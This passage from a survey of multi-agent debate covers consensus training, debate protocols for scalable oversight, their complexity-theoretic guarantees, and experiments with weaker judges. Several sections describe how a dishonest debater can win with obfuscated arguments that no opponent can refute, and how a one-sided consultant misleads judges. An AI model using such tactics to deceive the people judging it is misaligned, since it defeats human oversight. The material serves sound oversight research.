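| Vote, no training | 51.4 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 47.2 |
| Discussion, no training | 55.7 | 53.4 | 18.2 | 51.6 |
| Training on a plain vote, then a vote | 53.4 | 48.6 | 18.9 | 52.2 |
| One model trained on discussion, answering alone | 48.9 | 50.2 | 17.2 | 48.8 |
| One model trained on discussion, then discussion | 56.8 | 56.8 | 19.2 | 52.4 |
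| Separately trained copies, then discussion | 60.6 | 58.8 | 22.5 | 57.4 |

The full method beats training on a plain vote by 3.6 to 10.2 points, but it uses more compute because it also holds a discussion for every test question. A single model trained on the discussions and answering alone improved by only 0.6 to 4.6 points. Most of the benefit therefore depends on holding a discussion for each question.

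Training the copies separately added two to five points over using one trained model for every role. It also helped when training was repeated. After five rounds, Phi-3 had reached 66.0% and Mistral 28.2%, while a single model trained on its own output stopped improving after the first round and then got worse. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute the difference to the separate copies' answers staying more varied.

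### Training one model on the consensus

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, wanted a model that would also do better alone. In their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, three copies discuss each training question for two rounds. The final vote divides their responses into a majority and a minority, and training makes the majority responses more likely relative to the minority ones. For a majority response $y^+$ and a minority response $y^-$, one version minimises

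$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), normally used with pairs of responses that people have ranked.

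Samanta and colleagues trained four small models on 1,500 questions per benchmark. They compared this method with two others that used the vote taken before the discussion, one as a TTRL-style reward and the other with DPO. The table shows the change in single-answer accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Training signal | Qwen 2B | Llama 3B | Phi 4B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
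| MATH | Vote before discussion, as a reward | 18.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| MATH | Vote before discussion, DPO | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| MATH | Vote after discussion, DPO | 16.7 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| GSM8K | Vote before discussion, as a reward | 24.5 | −22.3 | 4.8 | −13.5 |
| GSM8K | Vote before discussion, DPO | 15.9 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 12.9 |
| GSM8K | Vote after discussion, DPO | 23.8 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 18.2 |

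This comparison is better evidence that discussion helps than the earlier ones, because every trained model answers once and alone. With DPO, the vote after discussion gave the larger gain in all eight cases. But the second round doubles the number of responses behind each pseudo-label, so compute is still unequal. The discussion version also included the other copies' responses in the training prompts, so better pseudo-labels may not explain the whole difference. For Qwen, the plain-vote reward did slightly better on both benchmarks.

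Some of the improvement came from models learning to finish their answers within the 256-token limit, which untrained models often reached before giving a result. The researchers report that the gains persist without the limit and come mostly from better reasoning. But the headline gain of 16.3 points on GPQA only raised Qwen from 0.5% to 16.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing if the questions kept their usual four options.

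### When the group agrees on a wrong answer

In one of Samanta and colleagues' examples, the question is when a couple must leave home for an 8 p.m. flight if the trip to the airport takes an hour and they want to arrive two hours early. The three copies of the model first answered 7 p.m., 9 p.m. and 5 p.m., which is correct. After reading the others' answers, the first copy switched to 9 p.m. The third explained the others' mistake and kept its answer, but was outvoted.

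Training on this discussion with DPO would favour the 9 p.m. responses and make the correct one less likely. Subramaniam and colleagues' method would only leave the correct response out of the training data. But if a copy had switched from the right answer to the majority's wrong one, that method could use the switch as an example of a successful correction.

Before training, the vote after discussion was right on only 32% to 44% of Samanta and colleagues' MATH test questions, so most of the pseudo-labels it produced for similar training questions were probably wrong. Training on these labels still helped. For Llama 8B, using the group's answer as the reward gave a group accuracy of 44.8% on MATH and 84.2% on GSM8K, compared with 48.6% and 83.2% when the reward used true labels.

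A likely explanation is that unrelated errors largely cancel across questions, as Wilson and colleagues suggested for plain majority votes. Many of the wrong answers chosen here weren't ones the copies had agreed on. In nearly half of Qwen's GSM8K discussions before training, the copies failed to agree and the method picked an answer at random. But Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify a model's existing biases, which wouldn't cancel.

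A unanimous vote on the final answer can also hide disagreement about the reasoning. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) proposes measuring how often models that give the same answer contradict each other in the steps leading to it. Training on the responses that win the vote can reinforce incompatible arguments for the same answer.

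## Debate before a judge and what it can guarantee

In multi-agent discussion, no model gains anything by exposing another's mistake. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game that rewards models for doing so. They wanted a way to train models on questions that a human judge can neither answer nor check alone. The game works as follows:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
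2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes each debater better at winning.

Copies of one model can play both sides. After training, a developer can stop the game at the second step and use the answer, so the debates mainly produce a training reward.

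Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters advising someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge's favourite may change with every statement, so the debate should end only when one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow one line of argument rather than listing every argument about beaches and weather, and a debater who abandons that line for another loses. If both are strong, each has steered the debate towards the line that suits it best, so the outcome is evidence about the arguments they left out. Similarly, an amateur who couldn't judge a single move in a game of Go can learn something about which of two professionals is better by watching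 them play.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. If the claim holds, they expect telling the truth to be the best strategy for both debaters, and hope that training will lead the debaters to this strategy and keep them there. Debate also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. For example, they can't usefully argue about how a tossed coin landed if neither can show it to the judge.

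### Finding one wrong number among eight

Suppose the question is what the numbers 3, 7, 2, 6, 5, 4, 8 and 4 add up to. The correct sum is 39, but Alice claims 40. The judge has time only to add pairs of numbers and to look up one entry in the list. Alice therefore has to claim a sum for each half of the list, and Bob picks the half to challenge. She then splits that half in the same way, and so on.

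| Challenge | Alice's claim | Her split | Correct values | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight numbers sum to 40 | 18 and 22 | 18 and 21 | The last four numbers |
| 2 | The last four sum to 22 | 9 and 13 | 9 and 12 | The last two numbers |
| 3 | The last two sum to 13 | 8 and 5 | 8 and 4 | The last number |

The judge looks up the last number, finds a 4 where Alice claimed a 5, and decides for Bob. Alice could have put the error in the first half or spread it over both. But two correct halves can't add up to a wrong total, so at least one half is false at every step. If she had claimed 39 instead of 40 and split it honestly, every half would have been correct, and Bob could not have won.

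Doubling the length of the list adds only one challenge, so a list of a million numbers needs 20. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the prime numbers below some large number. Alice states how many there are in the whole range and in its lower half, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat this on that half until one number is left. If the upper limit has 100 digits, this takes about 330 challenges. The judge only subtracts and, at the end, tests whether one number is prime, which a computer can do quickly.

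To win, Bob has to know which half is wrong. He can add up the eight numbers himself, but in the primes example he has to count primes over an enormous range, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

### What the PSPACE theorem says

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe how far a weak judge can get with the help of debaters. They model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge working alone can answer only fairly easy questions. If one model may propose a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle. With an opponent, the judge can settle whether Alice has a statement that no reply from Bob can defeat. In symbols, with $H$ for the judge, $q$ for the question,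 $x$ for Alice's statement and $y$ for Bob's reply,

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y) = 1$$

Each further turn adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply", which lets debate handle harder questions. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. The tree of possible games is far too large to search, but a judge who knows only the rules can score the single game that two perfect players would play.

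According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the correct answer. Optimal play requires both debaters to find the best statement in every position, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for the hardest of these problems. The judge must also apply the rules without error. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect trainable models to cover all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that a judge's limited computing power need not restrict which questions debate can settle, provided the debaters' computing power is unlimited.

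### How much the judge has to read

The theorem allows the judge to read the whole debate, which could be very long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits of the question and the debate that a judge can read and still decide correctly.

Their method replaces the series of challenges with a single one, which they call cross-examination. Any computation on bits can run on a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate, its output and its two inputs. In the earlier example, Alice would write out all seven additions at once and Bob would point to a wrong one. For a circuit with $s$ gates,

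$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2 s + 3$$

so a computation with a billion gates needs about 33. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same trick to the judge's own work. Alice writes out the computation by which the judge would have reached a verdict on the full debate, and Bob points to an error in it. As a result, a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The converse also holds, apart from a technical allowance for advice that depends on the length of the question. Problems beyond that class need more.

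A judge can't do much better. If the judge reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, there are at most $2^\ell$ different positions the judge could read across all the values those bits could take. So if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least 20 bits. Choosing positions at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem fixes the number of checks only up to a constant factor, so it doesn't quite support their conclusion that a million-bit question needs only about 20, however complex the problem. If the number of gates in the judge's computation is the cube of the question's length, their construction requires about 63 bits, which is still very few. But Alice has to write out the entire computation, and the proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open whether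 so few checks suffice when their power is limited.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument because real debaters have limited computing power. For example, Alice might claim that a number of about 600 digits is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know the claim is false because a fast test, Miller-Rabin, shows that the number isn't prime. Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number. Nobody knows a feasible way to do that, and RSA encryption depends on its difficulty.

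If Alice splits her claim into ten parts in each of six rounds and a single chain of false claims runs through the argument, Bob can only guess which part is false at each step. He reaches the false statement in one debate out of a million. In the others, the judge checks a true statement and decides for Alice. Debate assumes that inventing a lie is harder than refuting it, but here Alice invented the lie with almost no effort, and refuting it would take more computation than is available.

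The judge can't solve the problem by believing Bob when he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because honest arguments can be just as long and a dishonest Bob could say the same about them. In the factoring example, an honest Bob could explain the Miller-Rabin test, but often a debater doubts a conclusion because of experience or intuition that he can't turn into an argument.

Barnes, Christiano and their collaborators encountered this problem in 2020, when they had people debate physics questions. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out that such arguments arose there without anyone designing them, and suspect that training would tend towards them in some settings. None of this contradicts the PSPACE theorem, because a Bob with unlimited computing power could factor the number, but it does mean we can infer little from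 the theorem about debaters who could actually exist.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make Alice commit to every detail in advance, so that she can't hide an error in a claim she has yet to explain. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), the debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a human can judge. Bob reads it and names a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can always win with a feasible amount of computation, because the whole argument is short enough to read through.

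To defend the false claim about the 600-digit number, Alice would have to show, interval by interval, that the number has no factor, breaking the argument down into steps that a judge can check. She couldn't finish. An honest opponent could write out the Miller-Rabin test and the proof that it works.

The drawback is that the argument must be long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to requiring a programmer who submits a change to a large piece of software to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Without this requirement, a reviewer could ask about one function, then one line of it, and leave the rest unexplained.

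The full argument a human would need may be too long to write out, even when the model's own reasoning is short. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* distinguishes the steps that another AI could judge from the much longer series that a human could. If a model reaches a conclusion in 100,000 steps and the human version grows with the square of that number, the human version would have ten billion steps. Researchers therefore returned to splitting claims one at a time, and had to deal with obfuscation again.

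### Giving probabilities instead of pointing to a flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed what Bob has to do. In their prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. The debate starts with Alice's answer and Bob's probability for the claim in question, and each round then works as follows:

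1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a few parts. A rule agreed in advance determines how the parts decide the claim, for instance that all of them must be true.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
4. The judge compares Bob's old probability for the claim with what his new probabilities imply. If they differ in the direction that Alice named, she gains. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
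5. Alice chooses one part, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a human verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities. If $p$ is Bob's probability for a claim and $v$ is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't, Alice's reward in that round is

$$R = a\,(v-p)$$

where $a$ is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Earlier rounds use the same formula with a smaller weight. There $v$ comes from a combination of parts drawn at random according to Bob's new probabilities. Alice also receives a small bonus at the start, which depends on how far Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.

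In the earlier example, one of an argument's ten parts is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the whole claim a probability of 0%. He says that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he gives each part 90%. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she picks a part and says that 90% is too low, nine times in ten the human finds it true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, because she knows no more about the flaw than Bob's probabilities already reflect.

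### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can misuse this freedom to doubt. Suppose all ten parts are true, but Bob gives each of them 90% and the whole claim 0%. Although he is completely wrong about the claim, he is off by only ten percentage points on each part. In the next round he can split that error again by giving each of ten smaller parts 99%. After three rounds he is off by a tenth of a point on each part, which leaves Alice almost no error to expose.

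Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. Suppose each part may be wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, in any pattern. The split is $\rho$-stable if

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose a claim says that most of 90 studies find a drug effective, and 60 of them do. The claim fails if 15 of those 60 are wrong. If the 15 are chosen at random, each of the 60 has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to change, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its parts, one wrong part is enough to overturn it. When that part is chosen at random, each part has only a 10% chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 10.

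The original definition of stability caused an error in the paper. According to a revision from July 2026, the main theorem was wrong, and Chen, Li and Xun, the last three of the paper's six authors, found and fixed the mistake. The original definition limited changes in the conditional probability of each part given the others, while the corrected one limits changes in the probability of each part by itself. In the ten-part example, each part by itself has a 90% probability of being true, but that probability falls to zero if the other nine are true.

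With the corrected definition, the theorem gives two guarantees. Let $d$ be the number of times Alice splits a claim. If she answers honestly, uses stable splits and can answer every question that arises, her expected reward is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice adopts, Bob also has a strategy that needs only moderately more computation than hers and limits her average reward to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly. She therefore does best by being correct. The second guarantee doesn't depend on stability, so although Alice can't defend a true conclusion that has only unstable arguments, false conclusions don't become easier to defend.

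The stability requirement excludes most mathematical proofs, because a single wrong step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate only claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They defend stability much as Chen, Kalai and Xi defend robustness, by arguing that human judgments are imprecise.

Other conditions are more troubling. The proof's limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in a split. With three parts this factor is 512, and with ten it is over a billion. This is only an upper limit, but because of it the theorem, as it stands, covers a vote among 90 studies only if Alice can divide the vote into a series of small splits that are themselves stable. The reward for honesty is also small. With $\rho = 4$ and three splits, honesty earns Alice 1/256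 of a point, while a single verdict in the last round can change her reward by up to a whole point.

Most importantly, the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train him. It constructs him by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the correct answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure because it requires already knowing those answers. The right Bob also depends on Alice, since the theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then adapts to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

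### Paying for sensitive arguments with more checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that removes some of these conditions. Li, Xun and colleagues noticed that the stability measure $\rho$ equals fractional block sensitivity, a known quantity in complexity theory that measures how easily a few hidden errors among the parts can overturn the conclusion. In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob calculates $\rho$ from her answers. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice splits that part. At the end, a human judges a single small claim.

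Suppose Alice says that 60 of 90 studies support a conclusion when in fact there is no majority. At least 15 of the 60 must then be misreported, so Bob hits a false claim with a probability of at least 25% by picking one of the 60 at random. If she says that 50 of 99 studies support it, a single false report may be enough to reverse the result. Bob's chance is then as low as 2%, and $\rho$ is 50. In general, each split preserves at least a $1/\rho$ chance of staying on a false claim, so over $d$ splits

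$$\Pr[\text{Alice loses}] \ge \rho^{-d}$$

whenever her original answer is wrong. Repeating the debate makes it more likely that she is caught. If every claim in an argument with three levels rests on a vote of 60 against 30, the argument contains 729,000 small claims at the bottom. One debate exposes a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1/64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance. If every claim instead depends on all of its ten parts, there are only 1,000 small claims, but the same assurance takes about 3,000 debates. It would be cheaper to check all 1,000.

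Li and colleagues improve on the earlier guarantee in two ways. Their guarantee holds for every question, while the prover-estimator theorem holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater no matter what the other does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to a particular Alice. They expect this to make training more stable, but they haven't tested it.

They also prove that the number of human verdicts needed can't fall much further. If the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for verdicts, Bob and the judge together need on the order of $\rho^d$ verdicts to tell a true conclusion from a false one. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human verdict, but its debaters have to work through the entire argument. A better protocol would have to use knowledge of how people judge, or Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

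The current protocol doesn't use that ability. Bob never has to find out whether a part is true, so obfuscation can't hurt him. But a program that knows the agreed rule could do his calculation and pick the parts. This makes the protocol closer to the random checks in single-prover proofs than to the original debate, where the judge relied on an opponent who knew where the lie was.

The theorem also assumes that the human judges small claims correctly. If the human instead errs at random 5% of the time, an honest Alice loses 5% of her debates. A dishonest Alice loses about 6.4% if the human judges a false small claim in one debate out of 64. Rejecting Alice's answer after any loss would reject nearly every honest answer within 190 debates, and telling the two loss rates apart reliably would take thousands of debates.

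### The first attempt to train the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they describe as the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator were separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model. Each debate began with a claim that one answer was correct. The prover split the claim into parts, the estimator gave each part a probability, and the prover chose a part to pursue. Two stronger commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided the final claims by taking the majority result of several checks.

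Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator was updated in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, which roughly follows the advice to let Bob adapt. The prover was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The estimator was trained to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the correct value of 0 or 1. A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always outputs 50% scores 0.25.

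Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou got similar results with versions that had three and eight billion parameters. The largest took four days to train for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50% even though it was given the passage.

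Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because an equilibrium that exists in theory may not be one that training can reach. The theory does have this gap, since its proof relies on a procedure nobody can run, but their experiment is weak evidence that the gap caused the failure. They say the agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that hardly changed. The limitations they list could explain the failure more simply: small models, short debates, unreliable verdicts at the end and no reward for splitting a claim sensibly.

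The training also differed from the theoretical game, in which the estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. The estimator instead learned from correctness labels that the stronger models supplied for the parts. This should have made its task easier, since it didn't have to discover through play that honest probabilities are best. It still failed, which suggests that these models lacked the basic skills for the task, regardless of their incentives.

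Models of this size can therefore test very little of the theory. The guarantee for an honest prover applies only if the prover can split a claim into relevant parts and answer questions about each, and these provers couldn't split claims that way. The guarantee about the estimator assumes that it can use somewhat more computation than the prover, but here both were copies of the same small model. Song and colleagues had already found that models of one or two billion parameters gained almost nothing from judging answers to far shorter problems. The experiment also contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so it could not show whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

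Guan and Hou propose to build up to that test in stages. They would start with final claims that a program can verify, keep only splits whose parts bear on the claim, and train the estimator on those until its probabilities are reliable. They would train the two models against each other only after that, and add long arguments with hidden flaws once that training is stable.

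## Whether debate helps a weaker judge

Guan and Hou's small models couldn't split a claim sensibly, so their experiment provides little evidence about debate between capable models. Larger models can argue for an answer without special training. Researchers have had such models debate and measured whether reading the debate makes a weaker judge, human or model, more accurate. These experiments didn't test how a judge would cope with debaters trained to win.

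### Consultancy and the choice of baseline

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model, the consultant, argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. The standard version comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The judge sees two possible answers, and the experimenters tell the consultant which one to defend, choosing the wrong one half the time. The judge can question the consultant. The consultant may write twice as much per round as a debater, so both methods allow the same amount of argument.

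Michael and colleagues regard a consultant told to defend a false answer as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns only to sound truthful. The consultant shows how well persuasion works when nobody argues the other side.

In standard consultancy, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, but assistants in everyday use are rarely wrong that often. In open consultancy, the consultant works out its own answer and defends it. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 90% in open consultancy, compared with 50% in the standard version.

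The choice of baseline could reverse a result. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after standard consultancy. The published breakdown implies that they were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. If the consultant were right a share $q$ of the time, people's accuracy would be

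$$0.84\,q + 0.37\,(1-q)$$

This overtakes debate once $q$ passes 70% and reaches 79% when $q$ is 90%. The calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a consultant that chose its own answer, and that its mistakes would be no harder to spot. Neither assumption is certain, but a ten-point lead over standard consultancy doesn't show that debate would beat an ordinary, fairly reliable assistant.

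In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say they know of no published test in which any such method beat open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. Their own main experiment, which didn't use debate, shows how hard that is. They gave 106 people questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, along with answers from GPT-4 that were right 75% of the time. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, people were right 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up, which is about as well as they would have done by accepting every answer.

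A person working with a model may outscore it without catching its errors. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a model outscored both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on general-knowledge questions, people did best when they asked the model nothing further. Recchia's team suspects that people answered what they knew and copied the model on the rest. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and copies a model that gets 70% of the rest right would score 79% without catching any of the model's mistakes on unfamiliar questions.

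### Early experiments and hidden text

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the questions came from QuALITY and concerned science fiction stories that the judge could not read. Nineteen people, most of them experienced debaters, argued and judged. The debaters had the full story and could quote up to 250 characters of it per turn, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. If $p$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ the number of times the judge chose to continue, the judge's score was

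$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Before the deduction for length, a judge scored 0 for being certain of the right answer, −1 for giving it a 50% probability, and −3.3 for giving it 10%. Judges therefore did best by reporting their honest probabilities and stopping when they would learn little from another round.

Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Since judges nearly always began undecided, almost everything they knew about a story came from the debaters. A consultant defending a false answer has no reason to quote the passage that refutes it, but an opponent does. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of consultancy errors to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. The debates revealed less of the story, so debate probably helped by showing the judge the right passage. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants,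 debate had no advantage, perhaps because GPT-4 wasn't yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. According to the summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage.

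In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) included mathematics, programming and logic tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could. They found smaller gains from debate over consultancy, and judges who read debates did not consistently beat judges who answered the questions on their own.

Two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard QuALITY questions. These studies are harder to classify because Elasky and colleagues cite them as evidence about debates where the judge can see the passage, while Carro and colleagues describe them as debates where the judge lacks full access to the information. Both descriptions would fit judges who could see a long passage but had no time to read it.

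Much of the early gain therefore came from debaters quoting text that the judge could not see. Such quotes help someone who hasn't read the documents, but this gain doesn't show that debate helps a judge find the flaw in an answer they can see in full.

### Code and logic puzzles with nothing hidden

Elasky and colleagues tested that case with model judges on 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Hidden tests or solutions showed which answers were correct.

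A stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided for itself whether the answer was right and argued for its view. Both presented arguments in two rounds, and a weaker model then judged the answer. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the judge saw the same answer and the proposer's defence of it, but there was no critic.

The results use macro-F1, which treats accepting and rejecting as equally important. Let $TP$ be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, $TN$ the wrong answers it rejects, $FP$ the wrong answers it accepts and $FN$ the correct answers it rejects. Then

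$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} + \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

A judge that accepts every answer from a proposer who is right 74% of the time scores 74% on accuracy but only 42% on macro-F1. The choice of measure matters here because a one-sided defence makes judges more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone (%) | Judge solves alone (%) | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) |
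|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

Only the first three differences, all gains, are statistically significant. The original prompt urged the judge to be sceptical, which made it reject many correct answers in consultancy, so the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the safer estimate. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains may also be too high.

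In the three pairings that gained, the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of correct answers that the judge rejected hardly changed. If a developer used the verdicts as rewards, debate would therefore mainly reduce false positives, which are the more harmful kind of error. The Opus result is less clear, because the paper also reports that most of the changed verdicts for Opus went from rejecting a correct answer to accepting it. That is hard to reconcile with a nearly constant rejection rate unless the two figures use different baselines.

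### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the critic-judge pairings in which criticism helped from those in which it didn't. The critic has to classify answers more accurately than the judge can when it sees only the answer, and the judge has to test the criticism instead of just summarising it.

Debate helped the weaker judge in only three of the five pairings, although the debater was better at checking answers (76–91% accuracy) than at solving problems (60–74%) in all five. In the other two, the critic's macro-F1 was either slightly below the unaided judge's or less than a point above it. A strong model's criticism adds little when the weaker judge can already check answers equally well, even if checking is easier than answering for the strong model.

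To measure the second condition, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts for signs that the judge had done its own working. The judges that benefited from debate had done their own working in 91–100% of these verdicts. The figure dropped from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. Having a critic apparently led these two judges to check less themselves.

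*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one success and one failure. In the success, a programming problem asked for a tree with $n$ points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$, where a point's subtree is that point and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected $s$ as impossible only if it was smaller than $n$. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$. With three points, for example, the smallest sum is $3+1+1=5$, so a sum of 3 is impossible. The judge derived this limit itself, traced the program on that input and rejected the program.

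In the failed debate, the critic pointed out that a program worked for every whole number from 1 upwards but not for 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which the program treated 0 as a special case. The program contained no such case, and the judge confidently dismissed a valid objection.

The examples make the explanation plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. A measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairings above the other two by chance one time in ten, and the researchers considered several measures. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters. The successful pairings also used the most capable models and included both puzzle pairings.

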